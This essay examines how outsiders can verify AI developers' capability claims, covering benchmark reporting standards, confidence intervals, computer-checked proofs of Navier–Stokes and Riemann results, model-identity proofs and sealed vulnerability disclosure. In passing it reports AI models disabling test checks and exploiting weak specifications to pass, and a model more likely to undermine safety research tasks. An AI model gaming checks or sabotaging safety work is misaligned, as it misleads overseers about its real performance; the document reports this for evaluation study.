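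Missing settings can also make an honest change look suspicious. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists before the launch and 99.9% on the published page. Both numbers match runs in ARC Prize's table, at max and high effort, but a reader who saw only the two documents couldn't have known that. After the launch, OpenAI also lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back, and the table can't explain those changes.

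ARC Prize publishes its testing code, the settings file for each model, and replays of the model's moves in each game, which makes much of its testing easy to follow. Outsiders can rerun the public games, but the headline scores come from semi-private games that ARC Prize withholds so that developers can't train on them. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run and does not average, so the small differences between scores in the Provider Adapter column could be chance. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000, so a report needs a record of what the testers did as well as the written protocol.

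### Questions, grading and contamination

Readers can't judge a test without some idea of the questions. STREAM requires at least one sample question with an answer, and a note on whether it is typical. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, objected that this description didn't make clear whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. They suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. Publishing only one question also gives developers little chance to train on the test.

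Scoring rules can hide real progress. OpenAI's report on o3 gave it a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The older o1 had the same score. The report stated that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list, but did not explain what this easier version might conceal. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every right answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

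When another model does the grading, the report has to identify it. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured answers from models in their own family. They also want developers to state whether they compared the automated grades with those of human experts, and how well the two agreed.

STREAM has no separate criterion for contamination, which is a serious omission. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two ways a model can spoil its own score. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle online. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. NIST's testers have seen models disable checks in a coding test and crash a server when the task was to break into it. Only someone who reads the run records is likely to notice either problem, so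 a report should state whether anyone read them.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping some questions private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, it may have trained on the published ones. This comparison works only if the two sets are similarly difficult or the evaluator knows how their difficulty differs. For example, ARC Prize expects lower scores on its public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the semi-private ones because the public games are harder.

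### Attempts, uncertainty and baselines

A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A report that gives only one of these numbers should state which one it is. STREAM therefore requires reports to state the number of runs and the method of choosing among answers. Its worked example describes an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions and reaches 63.7% with a better harness, more computing time and the best of five tries.

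The score from one set of questions is also only an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well, is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

If two models answered the same 100 questions, comparing their results question by question is better than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one model got 83 questions right and the other got the same 83 right plus four more. That is stronger evidence of a difference than if they had the same total scores but each got a dozen or more questions right that the other got wrong. Outsiders can make this comparison if the developer publishes the result for each question. NIST has published a more elaborate statistical method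 for measuring uncertainty in benchmark results, which it tried on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

A baseline gives readers something to compare a score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They disclose that the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes Gemini's result look better than it should.

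STREAM also covers how much time the human participants had, what they could look up, and what they earned for doing well. Tired or badly paid experts would make a model look more capable than it is. A developer that has no human baseline must explain why. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it had not run a timed trial of people before comparing Mythos Preview with "all but the most skilled humans".

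### From the score to the release decision

The last group of criteria concerns how the developer used the results. For instance, the report must state what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer recorded this publicly or with a trusted outsider before running the tests. Otherwise the developer can decide what counts as a worrying score after seeing the results.

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met this criterion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how the combined results would lead to a higher risk rating. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but does not publish the details. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may want to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a fixed rule. They would be satisfied with a published list of warning signs, which the company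 could revise later if it explained why.

Developers should also disclose how long their staff had to consider the results before release. Companies have sometimes allowed only hours or days. The time allowed affects how far outsiders should trust the developer's interpretation of a test, though not whether they can repeat it.

### How much developers leave out

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They chose companies that already published more than most. Two analysts separately scored each test in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, then settled their differences in a meeting with a third. For lack of time, only one analyst first assessed Google's report, but all three then reviewed it together. Reed and colleagues sent the results to the companies for comment before publishing.

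The comparison used 23 criteria because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At least one report met 16 of them, fully or in part, on at least one test. No single test came close to 16. For the best-documented test in each report, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. The companies could improve quickly by copying one another. For the virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

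No report met the other seven criteria. All three lacked sample questions, a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and a full account of elicitation (the prompts, tools, harness and computing limits). An outsider would need those elicitation details to repeat the tests. Developers may have commercial or security reasons for withholding some of them, and Reed and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could check them privately and vouch for them.

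Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving over time. Simula's 2026 comparison did not use STREAM, so it can't show whether the scores have risen. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which is a step backwards. Simula also criticised Anthropic for putting a bad result beneath a reassuring headline in its system card. The result came from tests by the UK's AI safety institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks.

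The monitoring tool built for *Evaluation Cards* checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method to see whether the public record included the minimum settings for a rerun. For an ordinary benchmark, these were just the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the limit on answer length. At least one required setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also needed a harness, a test plan and limits on the run, and the plan and limits were missing every time.

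The tool had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the third parties had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers had recorded none. The true gap may be smaller, because the tool collects its data from leaderboards, standard evaluation software and volunteers, and may miss a setting that a developer printed only in a long PDF. Even so, a setting that hard to find is not much use to someone trying to rerun the test.

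The tool also showed that 98.2% of the pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Epoch AI found much smaller gaps when it reran GPQA Diamond, but that was a single benchmark that Epoch ran itself, whereas the *Evaluation Cards* data mix results from many setups.

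In *EvalCards*, an earlier project with a similar name, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a short form to accompany a model wherever people download it. The form lists the benchmark, scoring method and kind of prompt for each result, and has a space for outside risk assessments. They tried it on three models, and much of it stayed empty. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they had no scoring method to enter for six of the eleven capability results, no safety tests and no outside assessment.

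Their proposal also gives outsiders a way to dispute a result, which STREAM lacks. A developer would name the team responsible, provide a form for objections, and publish a deadline for replying. If the objection held up, the developer would have to correct the card or run further tests. Someone who reran ARC-AGI-3 and got 62.7% could have used this process to ask why their score differed from the reported one.

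### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish similar lists, all of them voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST issued in January 2026 and opened for comment until 31 March. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton responded that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. A model that averages 80% may fail the same questions every time or different ones on each run, and a user would want to know which.

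*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and is mainly for third-party evaluators. The Network is a group of government bodies that includes those of the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Its advice on harnesses fits the ARC-AGI-3 dispute well. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they may give each model different prompts and settings if they want to know the best it can do. Anyone who adjusts the test along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Readers could then see how many setups a developer had tried before publishing the best result.

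The network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents, though it refers readers to other documents on testing agents. Most of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview involved agents working through many steps on real software, so the guide would give a developer little help with such claims.

ISED's advice is shorter and covers more kinds of test. ISED says evaluators should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. This is partly so that others can repeat the test "where feasible". ISED also advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers and to describe in general terms what they have withheld.

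### A vague claim rewritten

Consider the sentence "Mythos Preview can hack Firefox 72% of the time". Anthropic did not write it, but a reader could easily take it away from the 72.4% success rate in the system card. The card's own details allow a much better version:

> In 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes, Claude Mythos Preview built a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times (72.4%, 95% confidence interval 67% to 78%). The test environment did not include the browser's process sandbox. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, and without them the success rate was 4.4%. Each attempt used model version V, prompt P and harness H, with a limit of T tokens. A separate file defines a working exploit and gives the result of every attempt.

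The letters stand for details that an outsider would need to fill in before repeating the test. The interval comes from the Wilson method, a standard formula for success rates that also reproduces ISED's range for 83 out of 100. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.724 and n = 250, this gives 0.721 ± 0.055, or about 67% to 78%.

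The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and these probably were not. Five attempts on the same group of crashes are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would in effect have had 50 attempts, and the interval would widen to between 59% and 83%. The truth is probably between these two cases, and an outsider could work it out from the result of each attempt. An interval describes what would happen if someone repeated this test, so it can't account for the reliance on two bugs. The 4.4% is a better guide to how the model would do on a version of Firefox in which those bugs were fixed.

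### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary can meet these requirements without including the prompts, the test harness or the number of attempts, and the duty to publish doesn't cover ordinary benchmark claims such as a coding score.

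The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers have since amended it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, does not require reproduction steps.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties include testing the most powerful models for serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

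The code comes closest to requiring repeatable tests. Its third appendix requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. But developers can show this to the AI Office without publishing the steps, so the public may see only the summary.

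## The view that a checkable result is enough

Some claims need no reproduction steps. If a developer says that its model has factored 8,051 into 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, without access to the model. The prompts, the harness and the number of attempts don't affect whether the answer is right. People who hold this view accept a claim about a result once outsiders can check the result, and they treat how the model produced it as a separate matter.

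Some software flaws come close to this standard. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer separates real errors from imagined ones by watching a running program and reporting any illegal use of memory. All 112 bugs that they had earlier found with Opus 4.6 and sent to Firefox were real. But the tool doesn't measure how much an attacker could do with an error. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that crashes the video software FFmpeg, but Anthropic's researchers thought it would be hard to exploit any further. Mathematics leaves less to judgement, because a computer can check the whole argument.

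### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines "even" (n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k) and states the theorem using that definition. Then they write the proof. If m = a + a and n = b + b, the rules of addition turn m + n into (a + b) + (a + b), so m + n is even, with k = a + b.

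Authors usually leave the routine steps to small search programs called tactics. Lean expands the result into a complete proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom, or a theorem it has already checked. A tactic or an AI model may produce a bad step, but the kernel will reject it.

A reader should also check what the proof assumes. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, and it lets an author add axioms, including one that assumes the conclusion. Both are easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, along with any use of "sorry". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof, which took the company's model Claude around eleven days, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry". Anyone who downloads the proof can check this by generating the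 same list.

The kernel could itself have a bug, which is a reason to use more than one checker, since a mistake would then have to get past all of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He worked with Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

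No checker can determine whether a formal statement matches the question people were asking. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* describes a tool that takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and tests whether the proof is valid Lean and proves the statement. The user has to get the statement right. Questions of the form "prove or disprove that this sum converges" are especially awkward, because the Lean version contains a blank for the answer. A solver who fills the blank with "the sum converges" only has to prove that the sum converges if and only if the sum converges. Lean will accept that, so a person has to check what went into the blank. When researchers rewarded AI models for writing programs that passed a formal check, some models exploited weak specifications and never solved the intended task.

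Still, for a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician would have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, and could leave the other millions of lines to the computer.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Versions A and B state that the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D state that it can break down under some smooth outside force.

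On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of Clay's statements C and D, with a Lean version. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. Anyone can run the Lean file, but people still have to confirm that its statement has the same conditions as Clay's, such as three dimensions, viscosity and a smooth force. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026), a report in Spanish, described this as the check that mathematicians still had to make.

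The exact statement matters because "Navier–Stokes solved" could describe more than one theorem. OpenAI's proof needs an outside force. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that does not, which is a stronger result. Mathematicians can trust both proofs and still want to understand them better. In a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao listed the November results by how "digested" they were, starting with one that had both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. According to Diario TI, Clay's rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider awarding the prize, which OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim.

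### How OpenAI found the proof

OpenAI also said that about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model working at the same time, reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. It said its public model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Checking the Lean file can't confirm these process claims, because the file would pass regardless of who wrote it or how long they took.

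| Claim | Kind | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth force can make the flow break down | Result | The Lean proof and a reading of its statement |
| About 10,000 agents took 88 hours | Process | OpenAI's account; the run records would settle it |
| The agents worked out the mathematics | Process | OpenAI's description of its prompts |
| Nobody at OpenAI saw Buckmaster's unpublished work | Process | OpenAI's denial; access records would help |
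| The model learned nothing from Buckmaster's use of OpenAI's products | Process | OpenAI says it can't rule this out |

Outsiders can at least test whether the numbers are consistent. OpenAI reported that the Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). If 10,000 agents wrote them over 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second. Many of the agents may have joined late, because OpenAI moved them over from other problems only after a smaller group had solved a related problem in about 50 hours. That would leave at most 38 hours, for an average of about 95 tokens a second. Both speeds are believable for a large model, so the figures are consistent, but invented figures could be too.

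OpenAI's account also shows that people steered the work. Staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. When the agents solved the related problem for the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity), staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. It is fair to say that AI agents found the proof, but not that they found it unaided.

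### The credit dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI models to extend a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published Lean-checked proofs that three sets of fluid equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, can break down under a smooth outside force. They held back a fourth result, on a modified form of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check had not finished. Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mathstodon that "external events" had forced them to publish far earlier than planned.

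According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had pursued Navier–Stokes once it learned of the method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. He also said that drafts of the work had passed through Codex, but that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was not accusing it of doing so.

OpenAI accepts part of this account. It started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, and later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, and it credits them with solving the forced Euler problem first. It points out that its Euler result is a different theorem, with no outside force, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its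 models, but can't rule it out. According to Live Science's September report, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, which would mean that only his older prompts could have.

OpenAI's proof was not independent of the rumour, and knowing that someone else has solved a hard problem is a useful hint. But OpenAI apparently didn't learn from the rumour which way the answer went, since it assigned agents to all four versions. Mathematicians can check for copying by comparing the published arguments. Tao described Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach as adding one small, rapidly varying correction after another, each amplified by the flow already there, whereas OpenAI's solution is a single shrinking vortex. Direct copying looks unlikely from these descriptions.

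It is harder to check whether the model learned the pair's ideas from its training data. OpenAI offered to show them all its prompts, which could reveal whether anyone had typed in the ideas, but an auditor would need OpenAI's records of its training data to find out what the model had learned beforehand. The answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect who deserves credit for it and whether the claim that the model came up with the ideas itself holds.

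### A five-page counterexample

Anthropic's paper of 2 December 2026 on the invariant subspace problem raises fewer questions about credit, but it combines the same two kinds of claim. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper, which Anthropic signed with the name of its model Claude, proves that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

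The formal statement needs care here as well. If it left out the word "infinite-dimensional", a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because its only subspaces are zero and the whole space. Lean would certify that proof, but the real problem would still be open. Since the paper is only five pages long, specialists can also check the argument themselves, which nobody can practically do with 17 million lines.

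Anthropic claims that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic researchers then confirmed it. The signature adds no evidence. As with the FreeBSD exploit, only a record of the run would show how much the model did by itself.

### What one success leaves open

A correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it, whereas an experimenter who reports only the best of many tries may be reporting luck. Failed attempts at a proof still matter to anyone who wants to know what the model will do next time, or what it will cost.

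In the OpenBSD search that Carlini and colleagues described, one of about a thousand runs found the 27-year-old flaw, and the search cost under $20,000 in total. That success proves that the chance of finding the flaw isn't zero, but it gives very little information about how large the chance is. If every run had the same chance, the best estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval (exact binomial) from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from about one run in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding the flaw again could be anywhere between about $3,600 and $790,000.

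The search method makes the rate even harder to interpret. Each agent focused on a different file, so probably only a few of the thousand runs looked at the one with the flaw. An agent that started on the right file might succeed far more often, which affects how to interpret outsiders' later attempts to repeat the finding. Anthropic also picked this flaw as the most serious after seeing all the findings. There were several dozen others, so a buyer who would be happy with any of them would pay at most about $550 each, before paying people to check them.

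Another test in the same post gives a much better estimate of the success rate. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data can enter a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, or about one in 700 runs (95% interval 0.08% to 0.26%). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 never did, which suggests a rate below about 0.04% for each. These calculations treat the runs as independent, but the results still show that Mythos Preview usually failed and was clearly better than the older models.

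OpenAI disclosed part of the total effort behind its Navier–Stokes result. It had set its agents on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens in total. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and at that price the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run, though Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Solving one of the six problems does not amount to a success rate of one in six, because OpenAI took agents off the other problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

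### Tying an answer to a model

One process claim that may become checkable is which model wrote an answer. In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to a model's reply. According to *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (PYMNTS, 2026), Anthropic's blog post gave the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money.

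The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. When the model answers a request, the provider computes a proof that these weights produced this output from this prompt. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the output, without seeing the weights. If another model produced the output, the check should fail.

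Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. But making the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that normal software needs to process the same text.

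Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol works as designed, but people must again check that the formal statements match reality. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs all agree. Its fast checking program has no formal guarantee, though it has agreed with a slower one written in Lean on every test proof.

A valid proof also covers less than a customer might think. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, points out that FlashProve checks only one token by default. An optional setting covers the whole reply but uses a looser test. If a provider cuts a reply short, the cut reply still passes as a complete, shorter one. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely next words that chatbots normally use.

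Customers don't normally get the version of the model that FlashProve proves, either. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from one setup to another, so FlashProve uses a whole-number version. Solberg reports that the two versions' top-ranked tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 3% of the time, if mismatches were independent. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail an exact-match check unless it served the whole-number version.

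Other designs make different trade-offs. Solberg's Sable covers every token and the sampling, but its proofs are much larger and would gradually leak the weights of a secret model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

Anthropic could use a system like this to show that Mythos Preview wrote a particular exploit in response to a particular prompt. Customers would still need someone they trust to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to Mythos Preview, and they would need to read the prompt, because the proof would be valid even if the prompt contained the finished exploit and told the model to repeat it. Proving long agent runs is far out of reach for now. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and proves about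 110 tokens a second on one GPU. At that speed, covering the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort would take about 37 years, even if OpenAI's model took as little compute to prove as Maverick.

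## The view that evidence can be sealed now and opened later

Developers who hold this view say that some evidence has to come out later than the claim. Publishing a proof lets anyone check it and harms nobody, but publishing the steps for triggering an unpatched software flaw could help attackers. To show that they had the evidence when they made the claim, developers can seal it now, publish a fingerprint of it, and open it once that is safe.

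### The case for waiting

In April, Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of most flaws but went public before the patches came. They expected models with similar abilities to become widely available, and they wanted defenders to start preparing before then. They thought the few flaws they could describe were enough to show how far the model had advanced.

Publishing the details can still be dangerous after a patch is released, because users may take weeks to install it and attackers can meanwhile compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mythos Preview did something similar in Anthropic's tests. Given only a CVE number and the identifier of a code change, it wrote working exploits for known flaws by itself, which Carlini and colleagues say used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. This is a better reason to hurry users into updating than to keep the details secret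 after the patch, since an attacker with a capable model can do without them.

Secrecy also protects users less if someone else is likely to find the same flaw. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic wrote in November that this was happening more often and that it no longer expected flaws to stay private for months.

### Disclosure windows

Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix flaws that Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that two sentences of the policy seem to conflict. In one, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. In the other, it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are consistent if Anthropic means to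 announce the flaw when the patch comes out and explain it fully 45 days later, but readers have to infer this.

Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on 1 June. If nobody fixes it, the details come out on 30 August. If a patch appears on 1 July, the full details follow on 15 August. If the patch appears on 29 August, just inside the deadline, the details follow on 13 October, 134 days after the report. Late patches like this are why the April promise has an outer limit of 90 plus 45 days.

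Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter disclosure windows for flaws reported from 1 January 2027: 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for the rest, and 30 days after a patch for full technical details. The longest normal wait for full details of a serious flaw would fall from 135 days to 60. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

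Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that Project Zero's deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero uses one deadline for all flaws, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that its new policy could make overworked maintainers burn out and give up.

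Shorter windows let outsiders check the evidence sooner, but Anthropic can extend them. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. In November it gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. An extension may well be right for the people who use the software. It is also an innocent reason for opening the evidence late, and a developer with weak evidence could give the same reason.

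### Three tiers for biology

Developers treat knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon differently from a software flaw, because the flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, while the knowledge can stay dangerous indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, worries about information that helps an attacker directly and about publicity that draws attackers' interest to a possibility they hadn't considered. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from biological safety tests into three groups, shown in the table below.

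| Tier and audience | What the developer shares | What this audience does not get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The public | The research question and field of biology; an outline of the methods; who took part; the models tested; an example task; the main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Detailed threat scenarios, methods and interpretation; how the testers strengthened the model |
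| 2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | The items missing from tier 1 | Specific weaknesses of a model; training data; private question sets |
| 3. The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | The items missing from tier 2 | Nothing |

An outsider would need some of the details in tier 2 to repeat a test. Developers can strengthen a model with a better harness or further training, and STREAM, the reporting standard for these tests, requires them to publish the harness. The Forum notes that many experts wanted these details to be public, but there was not enough agreement to put them in tier 1.

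How much a developer discloses in each tier also depends on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. If the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual. Readers would therefore get the most evidence for reassuring claims and the least for alarming ones, which is close to the problem that Vishwarupe and colleagues called an evidential inversion. Some protection for the public justifies this imbalance, but readers must then rely almost entirely on the developer and the trusted network when told that a model has reached "high" risk.

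The Forum proposes a time limit only for a model's specific weaknesses, which developers may share more widely once they have fixed them or after a set period such as 12 months. It does not propose sealing anything with a hash, but a developer could do so, and a government agency that later received the full report could confirm that it matched the sealed version. The public would gain little unless the developer also agreed to a date for opening it.

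### How Anthropic seals a finding

Anthropic used two versions of the same method. In the April post, Carlini and colleagues listed fingerprints of 15 documents, a mix of written reports and proofs of concept (files or programs that trigger a flaw). The documents covered web browsers, a phone's lock screen, the Linux kernel and other targets. In May, Anthropic launched a public ledger with one fingerprint for each finding.

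Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the ledger's method. Anthropic writes each finding as a JSON document, a plain-text format made of labelled fields. The fields are:

- an identifier, the software project, the title, the type of bug and the time Anthropic created the record
- the exact version of the code, the place in it where the flaw lies, and the time of discovery
- severity ratings from Claude and from the outside security firm that reviewed the finding
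- a description, technical details and reproduction steps
- a fingerprint of the proof of concept, made with an older method called SHA-256

Anthropic enters "null" for anything it did not know or chose not to commit to. It then produces the commitment hash by running the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into 128 characters. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash.

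The ledger shows more as disclosure proceeds. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, readers see only the hash and a commitment date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, they also see the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the identifier, the project and the type of bug, and publishes a "finding card" with the sealed document as a download.

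### Checking a made-up finding

Suppose a developer finds that a toy calculator gives the wrong answer to 2+2. It writes this document, much shorter than a real one:

```
{"bug_class":"wrong-answer","poc_sha256":null,"project":"toy-calculator","reproduction":["1. Type 2+2","2. Press ="],"title":"Calculator shows 5"}
```

The fields are in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, as in Anthropic's documents. A hash depends on every character, so a copy with the same facts in a different order would fail the check.

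The developer computes the hash and publishes it on Monday. An outsider saves the hash along with the date, and can't tell from it that the flaw has anything to do with a calculator. On Friday the maker of the calculator fixes it, and the developer publishes the document. The outsider saves it as "finding.json", with no line break at the end, and runs a few lines of Python:

```
import hashlib
text = open("finding.json", "rb").read()
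print(hashlib.sha3_512(text).hexdigest())
```

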